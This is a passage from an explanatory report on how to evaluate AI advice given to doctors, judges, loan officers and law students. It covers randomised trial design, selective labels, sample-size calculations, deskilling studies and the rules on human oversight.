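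The model used in the assisted arm can also change during a trial. One interviewee noticed that a model refused more requests after an update, although its name had not changed. If both arms run over the same dates, the comparison is still fair, but the result averages the effects of two versions of the model. Researchers can avoid this by getting the provider to keep one version available until the trial ends.

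### The effect of the offer and the effect of use

In the example with private chatbot use, the 5-point difference is the effect of being offered the tool. Researchers call this the *intention-to-treat* effect, and they calculate it by comparing everyone in the assisted arm with everyone in the control arm, whatever they did. To estimate the effect of using a model, they divide by the difference in use:

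effect of use = effect of the offer / (share using a model in the assisted arm − share using one in the control arm) = 5 / (0.8 − 0.3) = 10 points.

This calculation requires that the offer changes decisions only by changing whether people use a model. A training course that also teaches doctors to take a better history would break this condition, because the formula would count the effect of the course as an effect of the model. The calculation also assumes that the offer does not put anyone off using a model. Under these assumptions, the 10 points apply only to people who use a model if offered the tool but not otherwise. They may not apply to people who would have used a chatbot anyway, or who would use the tool only if their employer forced them to.

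When an offer of access barely changes use, dividing the offer's effect by the change in use gives an unstable estimate. In the Pakistani courts, access to JudgeGPT with targeted training raised the share of judges using AI by about 13 percentage points. Dividing by 0.13 multiplies both the effect and its margin of error by nearly eight.

Comparing users with non-users inside the assisted arm would be unreliable, because use of the tool was not randomised. The guidelines recommend reporting the effect of offering the tool as the main result and the effect of using it as a check.

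### Outcomes that nobody observes

Randomisation also helps when some outcomes are missing. Suppose a lender approves 700 of 1,000 applicants, and 35 of them default. The other 665 approvals were correct, but nobody knows whether the 300 refused applicants would have repaid. The share of correct decisions could therefore be anywhere from 66.5%, if all of them would have repaid, to 96.5%, if all would have defaulted.

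The problem of *selective labels* arises because the decision determines which outcomes we can observe. A bank could solve it by lending to everyone for a while, but that would be expensive, and a court could not release every defendant as an experiment. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) shows that researchers can still find out whether advice improves decisions.

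Suppose chance decides whether a loan officer sees a model's advice about each applicant. Let r be the share of all applicants who would repay if approved. Nobody knows r, but randomisation makes it the same in both arms, apart from sampling error. Let g₀ be the share of applicants in the unassisted arm whom officers approve and who repay, and g₁ the same share in the assisted arm. Every applicant who would repay is either approved or wrongly refused, so

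wrongful refusals without advice = r − g₀

wrongful refusals with advice = r − g₁

change in wrongful refusals = (r − g₁) − (r − g₀) = g₀ − g₁.

The unknown r cancels out, so the difference in wrongful refusals between the two arms depends only on loans that officers approved. The level of wrongful refusals in each arm remains unknown.

| Per 1,000 applicants | Unassisted | Assisted | Difference |
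|---|---|---|---|
| Approved | 700 | 720 | +20 |
| Approved and defaulted | 35 | 30 | −5 |
| Approved and repaid | 665 | 690 | +25 |
| Refused but would have repaid | Unknown | Unknown | −25 |

The assisted officers make 5 fewer bad loans and 25 fewer wrongful refusals, so 30 more of their decisions are correct. Looking at each arm separately would hide this difference, because the assisted arm's share of correct decisions lies between 69% and 97%, which overlaps almost completely with the unassisted arm's range.

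Here both kinds of error fall, so the assisted decisions are better however one weighs them. If the assisted officers had instead approved 750 applicants, of whom 45 defaulted, there would be 10 more bad loans and 40 fewer wrongful refusals. The lender would then be worse off if a bad loan costs more than four times as much as a wrongful refusal. In general, with the cost of a bad loan set at 1 and that of a wrongful refusal at ℓ,

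change in total cost = (b₁ − b₀) + ℓ × (g₀ − g₁),

where b₀ and b₁ are the shares of applicants who are approved and default.

The missing outcomes cancel out of the comparison, but the estimated improvement is still subject to chance. With 1,000 applicants per arm, the 95% interval around the 3-point improvement runs from about 8 points better to 2 points worse. A trial would need about 5,100 applicants per arm to have an 80% chance of detecting an improvement of that size.

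The same reasoning works in medicine when doctors learn the true diagnosis only for the patients they test. If biopsies find 62 cancers per 1,000 patients in the assisted arm and 55 per 1,000 in the other, and are equally accurate in both, the assisted doctors miss 7 fewer cancers per 1,000 patients, even though the total number of cancers is unknown.

### What the derivation assumes

The first assumption is that the advice is assigned at random and that every case could have ended up in either arm. Ben-Michael and colleagues extend the method to records from ordinary practice, but then the recorded facts have to account for every important difference between assisted and unassisted cases. That is hard to believe if officers consult the model when something about an applicant bothers them.

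The second is that the advice affects the outcome only through the decision being studied. If a loan officer using a model approves the same applicant but sets a lower monthly payment, the applicant may be more likely to repay. The share who would repay would then differ between the arms, and r would no longer cancel out. The same happens if learning of a favourable recommendation changes how the applicant behaves. A lending trial should therefore fix the loan terms or treat each set of terms as a separate decision.

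The third assumption is that advice on one case does not affect another, which may not hold if decision-makers learn from earlier cases. The method also defines a correct decision by what would happen if the person were approved or released. If a defendant would commit a new crime whether or not the court required bail, the method counts requiring bail as correct, even though it would not prevent the crime.

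Comparing people with the model alone is harder, because the experiment has no arm in which the model decides. Suppose the model would have refused 40 applicants whom unassisted officers approved, and approved 90 whom they refused. Of the 40, 10 defaulted, so the officers made 10 errors and the model would have made 30. Nobody knows how many of the 90 would have defaulted. Overall, the model alone would make between 70 fewer errors than the officers, if none of the 90 would have defaulted, and 110 more, if all of them would have. Ben-Michael and colleagues show how to calculate the narrowest possible range using data from both arms.

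### The bail experiment

Ben-Michael and colleagues applied the method to their own experiment in Dane County, Wisconsin. *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (2020) describes it as the first field experiment of its kind. At a first hearing, the judge decides whether to release an arrested person on a signature, without payment, or to require *cash bail*, a deposit for release. The Public Safety Assessment uses age and eight or so facts about criminal history to rate the risk that the person will miss a court date, commit a new crime or commit a new violent crime. A fixed formula turns these ratings into a recommendation.

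The researchers randomised, for each case, whether the judge saw the score and recommendation, so the same judge worked with and without them. They assigned cases over 30 months, from 2017 to 2019. The analysis covers 1,891 first arrests, about 40% of the cases enrolled, and the researchers present it as an illustration of the method rather than the final result. They used only first arrests to make it more plausible that earlier cases had not influenced the judge's decision.

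The recommendation had some influence, as the judge's decision matched it in 69.9% of cases when the judge had not seen it and 75.5% when the judge had. But the share of people who had to post cash bail hardly changed (25.2% and 25.6%). The decisions did not clearly improve either, because any change in the share of wrong decisions was small enough to be due to chance for missed court dates, new crimes and new violent crimes.

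This is evidence against a large benefit but not against a small one. By a rough calculation from the published totals, the share of wrong decisions has a margin of error of 5 to 7 percentage points, although the researchers' statistical adjustments probably narrow it somewhat.

Following the score's recommendation automatically would have produced more needless cash bail than the judge's own decisions, particularly for non-white people. The researchers could establish this because the score was usually harsher than the judge when the two disagreed. In 20.7% of unassisted cases, the score recommended cash bail but the judge released the person without it, so the researchers could see what happened next. The judge imposed cash bail against the score's recommendation in only 9.4% of unassisted cases, and what would have happened under release in those cases is unknown.

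Whether the score alone was worse than the judge overall depends on how the two kinds of error are weighted. For new violent crime, the data favour the judge if needless cash bail is at least 0.35 times as bad as a release that ends in such a crime. For missed court dates, they favour the judge only if needless bail is at least 1.63 times as bad as a missed date. The paper's introduction claims that the score alone also made significantly more errors about missed court dates when both errors count equally, but this contradicts the 1.63 threshold, because equal weighting is a ratio of 1.

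The researchers also gave the same facts to Llama 3, an open language model from 2024, and asked it to choose between release and cash bail. It too was harsher than the judge, and it made more wrong decisions overall. Far more capable models have since replaced it, so the result is weak evidence of what a current model would do. Llama 3 was also given only a dozen facts and one prompt, and had no access to the hearing. No judge saw its answers, so the experiment provides no evidence about judges who consult a language model. Researchers could use the same cases to test a newer model.

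The effect of advice may also depend on how an experiment presents and assigns it. *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind* (2025) uses the Dane County data to simulate how these design choices would change the estimated effect of advice on judges' decisions, but it cannot simulate their effect on defendants.

### How many patients a trial needs

Serious harm is usually rare, so a trial of safety has to be large. Suppose 2.0% of patients come to harm without the model and the researchers want to detect a fall to 1.5%. They accept a 5% risk of finding a difference when there is none, and want 80% *power*, an 80% chance of detecting the fall if it is real. The number of patients in each arm is

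n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₀(1 − p₀) + p₁(1 − p₁)] / (p₀ − p₁)²

where p₀ is 0.020, p₁ is 0.015, and 1.96 and 0.84 come from the normal distribution for the chosen error risk and power. This gives 7.85 × 0.0344 / 0.000025, or about 10,800 patients per arm.

That figure assumes that the trial randomises patients one by one. If it randomises clinicians, the patients of one clinician all share that clinician's habits, so each additional patient provides less new information. The *intracluster correlation* measures how alike the outcomes within such a group are, from 0 for no more alike than any other patients' to 1 for identical. With m patients per clinician and a correlation of ρ, researchers multiply the sample by

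1 + (m − 1) × ρ.

If each clinician sees 90 patients and ρ is 0.01, the multiplier is 1.89 and the trial needs about 20,400 patients per arm, or 227 clinicians. If ρ is 0.05, it needs about 58,800 patients per arm. Researchers rarely know ρ in advance, so they should estimate it from existing records and check how much the required sample size changes under other plausible values.

More patients cannot make up for too few clinicians. When ρ is 0.01, an unlimited number of patients from one clinician provide at most as much information as 100 independent patients. The trial therefore needs at least 108 clinicians per arm, however long it runs, whereas the Kenyan trial had about 50.

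Randomising patients appears to require fewer patients than randomising clinicians, but contamination can reverse this. If doctors apply what they learn from the model to their control patients, and harm in the control arm falls from 2.0% to 1.75%, the trial needs about 40,100 patients per arm. In this example, if randomising clinicians prevents contamination, it requires fewer patients once contamination would reduce the measured effect by more than about 29%.

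Most trials of AI assistance are much smaller than this. The studies that Paskov and colleagues discussed had a median of 110 participants. With 55 people per arm and one score for each person, a study has 80% power only for effects of at least 0.53 standard deviations. Such a study may be able to detect a large gain on written cases, but it has almost no chance of detecting a change in rare harms.

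### Why "no significant difference" is not evidence of safety

Suppose a trial has 1,000 patients per arm, and 20 come to harm without the model and 28 with it. The difference is not statistically significant, but its 95% confidence interval runs from 0.5 percentage points less harm to 2.1 points more, so the data are compatible with a model that doubles the rate of harm. A small trial will usually show no significant difference whether the model is safe or not.

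A *non-inferiority* trial puts the burden of proof on the tool. Before the trial, the researchers set a margin, the largest increase in harm they would accept in return for the tool's other benefits. They call the tool non-inferior only if the whole interval lies below that margin. With a margin of 0.5 points, different results would lead to these conclusions:

| 95% interval for the change in harm, in percentage points | Conclusion |
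|---|---|
| −0.9 to −0.1 | The tool reduces harm |
| −0.4 to +0.3 | Any increase is below the margin, but a reduction is unproven |
| −0.5 to +2.1 | The trial is too small to settle the question |
| +0.1 to +0.4 | The tool increases harm, but by less than the margin |

The last row shows how much depends on the margin. An increase of 0.4 percentage points means 400 more harmed patients in every 100,000. A hospital might accept that if the tool let it treat many people who would otherwise go without care, but probably not if it only saved doctors a few minutes. Researchers should therefore justify the margin by naming the benefit, and patients should have a say in how large the margin is.

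If the true rate of harm is 2.0% in both arms, a trial with this margin needs about 12,300 patients per arm for 80% power, or 23,300 with the same clustering as before. Halving the margin to 0.25 points would quadruple both numbers.

Contamination and low use are more dangerous in a non-inferiority trial than in an ordinary one, because they can make a harmful tool look safe rather than a good tool look useless. Two arms that work in nearly the same way will have nearly the same results. If only 30% of clinicians open a model that raises harm by 1 percentage point among their patients, the arms differ by 0.3 points and the tool may pass. Researchers should therefore require a minimum level of use before they draw a conclusion, and estimate the effect of using the tool as well as the effect of being offered it.

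### The 2026 guidelines

*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* collects advice on these problems from medicine, economics, psychology and software engineering. Its 33 guidelines are based on five principles, which are transparency and four kinds of *validity*, meaning conditions under which a conclusion follows from a study.

*Construct validity* concerns whether a measure captures what the researchers want to know. A rubric score that rises because answers get longer is a poor measure of diagnostic skill. *Internal validity* concerns whether the tool caused the difference. The guidelines recommend recording who actually uses AI, keeping the model version the same throughout, and giving both arms similar interfaces so that the effect of a better screen layout isn't mistaken for the effect of better advice. *External validity* concerns which other people,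 tasks and tools the result applies to. Researchers should say whom the participants represent and measure their experience with AI before randomising them.

*Statistical conclusion validity* concerns whether the data support the claimed effect. The most demanding guideline for it is that a new claim about the effects of AI should have a p-value below 0.005, instead of the usual 0.05. A p-value is the probability of a result at least as extreme as the one observed if the tool had no effect.

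Across many trials, the stricter threshold reduces the share of discoveries that are false. Suppose researchers test 1,000 tools, 100 of which have a real effect, with 80% power. At 0.05, they find 80 real effects and 45 false ones, so 36% of their discoveries are false. At 0.005, with larger samples to keep the power at 80%, they find 80 real effects and about 5 false ones. The guidelines give two other reasons for the stricter threshold. Early studies set precedents for later ones, and researchers can reach a striking result by choosing among many models, prompts and analyses.

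The stricter threshold requires larger samples. The trial that needed 10,800 patients per arm would need about 18,300, or 34,600 with clustering. If the trial were not enlarged, its power would fall from 80% to about 50%. Some of the trials with doctors would meet the threshold. For example, GPT-4's 6.5-point gain on management cases has a p-value below 0.001. The result for the traffic-light nudge, with a p-value of 0.016, would count only as suggestive.

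*Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) argues that studies of this kind should aim for a detailed description of how AI changes what people do, rather than statistical power or formal tests, because regulators do not currently need a single yes-or-no answer from them. That is reasonable for an early laboratory study. But a hospital deciding whether to introduce a tool does need a yes-or-no answer, and a description of doctors' behaviour will not show whether harm has risen from 2.0% to 2.5%.

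The 0.005 threshold makes sense for claims of benefit, especially those a seller will use, but it is a bad rule for harm because it makes a dangerous tool harder to detect. A p-value of 0.02 for an increase in deaths should be enough to pause a trial and investigate. The guidelines also advise treating p-values as degrees of evidence and reporting all harms, whether or not they are statistically significant.

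The guidelines also allow a less strict threshold for direct replications and for preregistered trials with more than 1,000 participants per group. They do not explain how to count a trial with 20,400 patients but only 227 clinicians per arm. According to the paper, nobody has yet tested whether following the guidelines improves research, and they need expert review and pilot testing before anyone uses them to design studies or make policy.

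### Subgroups and the analysis plan

An average can hide harm to some people. A model might help junior doctors and mislead senior ones, or work well for patients who speak the language of its training data and badly for others. Researchers therefore often divide participants into subgroups, but subgroup results are easy to misinterpret.

Suppose a model raises junior doctors' scores by 8 points (95% interval 1 to 15) and senior doctors' scores by 5 points (−2 to 12). The two gains differ by only 3 points, with an interval from −7 to 13, so the trial gives no good reason to think they differ, even though only the juniors' gain is statistically significant. Researchers should test the difference directly instead of concluding from the two separate results that the model helps juniors but not seniors. Detecting a difference as large as the overall effect takes about four times the sample, because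 each gain is estimated from half the participants and the uncertainties of both add up. The trial with 10,800 patients per arm would need about 43,000 per arm.

Chance findings also become more likely as a study runs more tests. A study that measures 12 outcomes in each of 4 subgroups can run 48 tests. If the tool had no effect and the tests were independent, there would be a 91% chance of at least one p-value below 0.05 and a 21% chance of at least one below 0.005. Ben-Michael and colleagues searched their bail data for the cases in which a judge should see the risk score, and found that showing it only for people with several high risk ratings would lower the share of wrong decisions by about 1 percentage point. A new experiment would have to confirm such a small gain before a court relied on it.

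To prevent such searches from being mistaken for tests, researchers register an analysis plan before they see any results. The plan should name one main outcome, the few subgroups that matter, the statistical adjustments and the rules for excluding anyone. Researchers can still explore the data afterwards, as long as they label those findings exploratory.

The plan should also specify how to handle patients whose outcomes are missing for ordinary reasons, such as a wrong telephone number. The Kenyan trial left 344 enrolled patients out of its analysis, more than the 196 whose treatment failed. When the outcome is this rare, a modest difference between the arms in which patients go missing can affect the result more than the tool does. Researchers can check for this by recalculating the result under pessimistic assumptions, for example that treatment in the assisted arm failed twice as often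 among missing patients as among those they reached.

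## Evaluation after the trial: new model versions, skill loss and legal duties

A trial tests one version of a model with one group of users. A hospital that later adopts the model will receive new versions, hire new doctors and perhaps change the screen that shows the advice, so it has to keep evaluating the model. Evaluation should also start before the trial, because cheaper tests can show that a tool is not worth trying on patients.

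### A staged path from past cases to routine use

The table sets out five stages for a tool that advises doctors. A court or a bank could follow the same order. At each stage, the organisation should define the conditions numerically before it sees any results.

| Stage | Question | Evidence needed to proceed | When to stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Past cases | Is the advice good enough to show anyone? | On local cases, it adds something to doctors' own judgements | A dangerous kind of error keeps recurring |
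| Silent running | Is it as good on today's patients and their incomplete records? | Accuracy and calibration close to those on past cases, in every main patient group | Accuracy drops sharply, overall or for one group |
| Supervised pilot | Can doctors use it safely, and do they use it at all? | Doctors open it and catch most of its serious errors | Supervisors repeatedly have to step in |
| Randomised trial | Do decisions or outcomes improve? | A gain on the main outcome, with any harm below the margin | Interim results show too much harm |
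| Monitoring | Does the benefit last? | Regular checks stay within fixed limits | A check fails, or the model changes without a retest |

In silent running, the model gives advice on real patients as they arrive, but the doctors treating them don't see it. The Epic Sepsis Model, a risk score rather than a language model, shows why this stage matters. According to *Augmentation or erosion?*, hundreds of American hospitals were using it before anyone tested it independently. When researchers checked it on 38,455 hospital stays, it had missed two-thirds of sepsis cases, and about 88% of its alerts were false alarms. Doctors couldn't have noticed these error rates because they see alerts one patient at a time.

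Silent running has to last long enough to reveal rare errors. If the true rate of serious errors is p, the chance of seeing none in n cases is (1 − p)ⁿ, which falls to 5% when p is about 3/n. A model that makes no serious errors in 300 cases could still have a true rate of one in 100. Ruling out a rate above one in 1,000 with 95% confidence takes about 3,000 cases without a serious error.

Silent running tests a language model only with a fixed prompt, because no doctor is asking it questions. The supervised pilot is therefore the first test of real conversations. During the pilot, a second clinician approves each decision before it takes effect, much as the on-site physicians in Nigeria protected patients from bad advice.

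Monitoring usually has no control group, so a rise in errors could come from sicker patients rather than a worse model. A hospital can partly solve this by giving each new version to a randomly chosen half of its doctors first. This adds little work, since everyone will get the new version eventually.

### Why a result ages

A more accurate model can lead to worse decisions if its mistakes are less familiar. Suppose a model gives 1,000 recommendations, of which 80 contain a wrong dose and 20 contain some other error. Doctors have learned to check doses, so they catch 80% of the dose errors but only 20% of the others, and 32 errors get through. A new version makes 10 dose errors and 50 others per 1,000 recommendations. The total has fallen from 100 to 60, but if doctors still catch the same share of each type, 42 errors now get through.

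Doctors may not adjust quickly, because people in the experiments by Jones and colleagues learned how reliable their adviser was only when somebody told them the right answers. Changes to the prompt or interface can have similar effects. A prompt that asks for shorter answers may remove a warning doctors relied on, and a screen that shows the advice earlier may lead them to accept more of it, whether or not it is right. The users change too, as new staff arrive without training and experienced staff stop using the tool or check its advice less often.

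Most models have a successor by the time a trial's results appear, as these three examples show.

| Trial | Model first available | Trial ran | Results appeared |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 and law students' work | March 2023 | Summer 2023 | November 2023 online, November 2024 in a journal |
| GPT-4 and doctors' diagnoses | March 2023 | December 2023 | October 2024 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro and law students' later reasoning | March 2025 | Autumn 2025 | April 2026 |

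Even studies released quickly online can lag behind new models. Choi and colleagues released their GPT-4 study eight months after the model came out, according to University of Minnesota Law School's *Profs. Daniel Schwarcz, Amy Monahan, and Jon Choi* (2023). Waiting for journal publication would have extended the delay to 20 months. Midwest Frontier AI's *Does AI Erode Legal Reasoning?* points out that Google had already released Gemini 3 Pro and a preview of 3.1 Pro when the study of Gemini 2.5 Pro appeared.

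### What carries over to a new version

Researchers can reuse the protocol, the rubric and the bank of cases, as long as they keep the cases private so that later models cannot learn them in training.

What researchers have measured about people's behaviour is also useful, because it allows a forecast. If people never abandon an answer that the model agrees with,

assisted accuracy = share both get right + relative AI reliance × share only the model gets right + relative self-reliance × share only the person gets right.

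The doctor in the earlier example corrected 63% of wrong first judgements after right advice and kept 44% of right ones against wrong advice. With the old version, the formula puts the accuracy of the doctor's final decisions at 0.66 + 0.63 × 0.19 + 0.44 × 0.09, or 82%. If a new version is right in 92% of the same cases, with the doctor and model both right in 71%, only the model in 21% and only the doctor in 4%, the forecast rises to 86%. The hospital can calculate this by running the new version on its stored cases, without recruiting any doctors.

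The forecast assumes that doctors respond to the new version as they did to the old one. If the new version's explanations are harder to follow and doctors make only 40% of the possible corrections, accuracy will be 81%, slightly lower than before the update. So with every new version, the hospital has to retest the model's accuracy, calibration and kinds of errors, and then run a small study to check whether the two reliance rates have changed.

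### Whether slow trials are still worth running

Midwest Frontier AI, a consultancy whose author commented on a draft of the Gemini study, argues that academic publishing is too slow to keep up with new models. People cite a recent paper to show that AI fails at a task that a current model may do easily. The consultancy sees more lasting value in studies of how people use AI.

Some trials have to be slow because the outcomes they measure take years to appear. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes MASAI, a Swedish trial in which 105,934 women had their mammograms read either with an AI system or by the usual two readers. An early safety analysis appeared in 2023, and the full detection results in 2025 (6.4 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.0 without). The researchers could not report the cancers that appeared between screening rounds until 2026. There were 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI and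 1.76 without, which met the trial's standard for non-inferiority. A benchmark could not have shown whether screening with AI, while detecting more cancers, also missed more that appeared later.

Findings that a model did not help go out of date fastest. The GPT-4 diagnosis trial found no clear benefit, but kidney specialists later scored 20 points higher with GPT-5, though under different conditions. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* still describes the GPT-4 trial as the only randomised trial of open-ended diagnostic reasoning, and omits the trials by Everett et al. and Bentegeac et al. A hospital that relied on the review would be judging current tools by a model from 2023.

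A slow trial is therefore a poor test of whether a particular model knows enough medicine, but it is still the best way to find out how using a model affects patients. Researchers can keep the results from going out of date as quickly by leaving the trial open and adding new model versions as new arms. Only long studies can show whether people lose skills when they rely on models.

### Law students after the model was taken away

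Nicholas Bednar, David Cleveland, Allan Erbsen and Daniel Schwarcz ran the Gemini study with about 100 second- and third-year students at the University of Minnesota Law School. They randomly chose which students used AI for the first of four linked tasks. Schwarcz says in the American Arbitration Association's *Can AI Make Lawyers Better?* that they expected students who had used AI to reason worse when they later worked without it.

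| Task | Time limit | AI group | Control group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summarise a legal rule from five sources | 75 minutes | Gemini | No AI |
| Answer six multiple-choice questions from memory | 10 minutes | No AI | No AI |
| Apply the rule to a client's case in a memo | 60 minutes | No AI | No AI |
| Revise the memo | 20 minutes | Gemini | Gemini |

The researchers told the AI group to upload the sources, ask follow-up questions and check the answers against the originals. According to University of Minnesota Law School's *Research Insights*, these students wrote summaries that were 50% to 70% better, and they finished faster. They also wrote better client memos, although nobody had AI for that task. When the researchers adjusted for the quality of the summaries, their advantage on the memos disappeared. Schwarcz concludes that AI had helped the students understand the law.

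Another possible explanation is that the AI group had better notes, since students could consult their own summaries while writing the memo. The adjustment cannot separate the effect of better notes from that of better understanding. The multiple-choice questions are a fairer test of comprehension because students answered them without any materials, but the researchers concluded only that AI did not reduce comprehension.

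In the last task, where students revised their memos with AI, weak memos tended to improve and strong ones to get worse. Schwarcz suspects that tired students with 20 minutes left accepted vague or repetitive wording from the model, but calls this speculation. Chance could produce the same pattern, because a memo that got a high grade partly through luck will tend to get a lower one the next time, even if the revision did not make it worse. No group revised without AI, so the trial cannot establish how much of the decline was due to the model.

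### Colonoscopists before and after AI

Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied specialists over months. In a colonoscopy, a doctor inspects the bowel with a camera and removes adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. In late 2021, four Polish centres introduced an AI system that marks possible growths on the screen, and switched it on or off according to the date. The researchers looked only at examinations done without AI, and compared those from the three months before the system was introduced with those from the three months after.

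Nineteen doctors, who had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies, found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 unaided examinations before they started using AI and in 22.4% of 648 afterwards. This was a fall of 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). After adjusting for patients' age, sex and reason for referral, the odds of finding an adenoma were 31% lower.

The drop in unaided adenoma detection is probably real, but AI may not be the reason. Poland suspended its national screening programme in January 2022, and the centres took more patients from their waiting lists. Total examinations rose from 795 to 1,382, so the doctors may have been rushed, but the researchers had no record of how long each inspection took. Examinations with AI found adenomas in 25.3% of patients, also below the earlier unaided rate of 28.4%. If the doctors had lost skill only when working alone,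 the AI-assisted rate should have stayed at 28.4% or risen. Different patients or a heavier workload would explain both figures, though the doctors may also have become less vigilant both with and without AI. The number of advanced adenomas per examination did not change.

*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period of AI use. It counted the colonoscopies in which doctors found a growth of at least 5 millimetres.

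| | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Less experienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

Neither group did clearly better or worse after the AI was removed than before it was introduced. But the interval for the change in the experienced doctors' odds runs from 24% lower to 12% higher, so a fall from 28% to about 23% remains possible. The less experienced doctors also had more time to learn between the first and last phases, which could hide a loss of skill. Pedersen and colleagues point out that the Polish doctors worked without AI on some days while still using it on others, and suggest that any loss may disappear once people stop using the tool.

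### Why the law and colonoscopy results differ

The Minnesota trial tested whether using AI for one task of up to 75 minutes left students better prepared for later tasks on the same legal problem. Testing their skill would have required a new problem with new sources and no AI. The Polish study tested doctors after weeks of exposure to AI, on a skill they use afresh with every patient. The students also had to question and check the model, while the doctors only had to look where a box appeared. Only the law students were randomly assigned to groups, as the Polish study was a before-and-after comparison.

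None of these studies shows how years of using a language model affect a doctor's or lawyer's unaided judgement. A study to find out would randomly assign trainees to work for a year with or without a model, and test everyone every few months on new cases without it. Schwarcz considers harm to long-term skill development the biggest risk, and says there are no data on it.

*Augmentation or erosion?* proposes that departments using AI periodically audit how well their staff work without it. Detecting a fall from 28.4% to 22.4% with 80% power takes about 820 unaided examinations in each period. The Polish doctors averaged about 42 each before AI and 34 after, so an audit could detect a decline across a large department but rarely in one doctor.

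### What reporting standards ask for

SPIRIT-AI lists what the protocol for a clinical trial of AI should contain, and CONSORT-AI lists what the trial report should contain. DECIDE-AI covers small early studies in live care, such as the supervised pilot. Under all three, researchers should identify the version of the system, describe what information went into it and how, explain how people used its output to make decisions, and report its errors. Under DECIDE-AI, they should also report users' training, how users' performance changed with practice, and any changes to the system during the study.

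These standards date from 2020 and 2022, before ChatGPT was released. Researchers testing a language model should also publish the full prompt and settings, and keep the conversations. The standards cover only what researchers disclose, so a trial can comply with all of them and still have too few patients or a poor outcome measure.

### What current rules require

The EU AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk systems, which include systems that assess individuals' creditworthiness, systems that help judges research and interpret facts and law, and most AI-enabled medical devices. The people overseeing a system must be able to understand its limits, stay aware of automation bias, and override or stop it. This requirement does not yet apply to most of the professional uses covered here. According to *Augmentation or erosion?*, an amendment that took effect on 27 July 2026 postponed the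 rules for stand-alone high-risk systems, such as those for credit and courts, from August 2026 to 2 December 2027. It postponed the rules for AI built into regulated products, such as medical devices, from August 2027 to 2 August 2028.

Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026) explains that a 2016 US law exempts some decision-support software from the definition of a medical device, but not software that analyses medical images. Arnold & Porter's *FDA Cuts Red Tape on Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) quotes one condition of the exemption, which is that the software must be intended to let professionals independently review the basis for a recommendation, so that they do not rely primarily on it.

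The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) relaxed its interpretation on 6 January 2026. It previously objected to software that gave a single recommendation, but Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) reports that the agency will now tolerate this where only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions. *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood* (Gonzalez and Newberger, 2026) notes that the guidance never specifically mentions AI. The condition about independent review concerns what the software is for and, as worded, does not require a developer to show that doctors review the reasons or catch mistakes.

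On 17 April 2026, American bank supervisors replaced their 2011 guidance on *model risk*, the risk of losses from wrong or misused models. The new version, announced in the OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), excludes generative AI because, the OCC says, such models are "novel and rapidly evolving". It therefore covers a conventional credit score but not a language model that drafts the credit memo, although the memo may influence the loan officer just as much. Fair-lending law still applies to the lending decision. According to FindKnowDo's *Bank Regulators Issue Updated Guidance on Use of Risk Management Models*, the guidance sets no enforceable standards even for the models it covers. Protiviti reports that the supervisors plan to request information about AI models, which may lead to further guidance.

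### Whether human oversight needs evidence

None of these rules specifies what share of a model's errors the person overseeing it must catch. *Augmentation or erosion?* notes that someone can satisfy a requirement for human oversight by signing off on recommendations without examining them.

Even a conscientious reviewer can make decisions worse. Let e be the share of the model's recommendations that are wrong, c the share of those that the reviewer corrects, and f the share of right recommendations that the reviewer wrongly overturns. If all errors are equally serious, review helps only when

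c × e > f × (1 − e).

If 5% of recommendations are wrong and the reviewer overturns 2% of the right ones, review reduces errors only if it corrects more than 38% of the wrong ones. If the model improves and only 1% are wrong, the same reviewer would add more errors than they removed, even if they caught every wrong recommendation. Human review that was justified for one version of a model may therefore need to be justified again for the next.

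People do more than catch errors, which is one objection to demanding such evidence. A judge hears the parties and answers for the ruling, and a doctor can notice something that is not in the record. A catch rate would not measure these contributions, which are good reasons to keep a person in charge. But if a hospital or regulator accepts an error-prone model because a doctor will check its advice, safety depends on c and f, so somebody should measure them.

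Before launch, planted errors can provide an estimate of both, and blind reviews of randomly chosen cases can check that estimate afterwards. The rate at which people override the model is not enough, because a rate near zero could mean either that nobody is checking or that the model is nearly always right. *Augmentation or erosion?* supports Daniel Sokol's recommendation that doctors record why they accepted or rejected a model's advice. Reviewers could then compare those reasons with what later proved correct.
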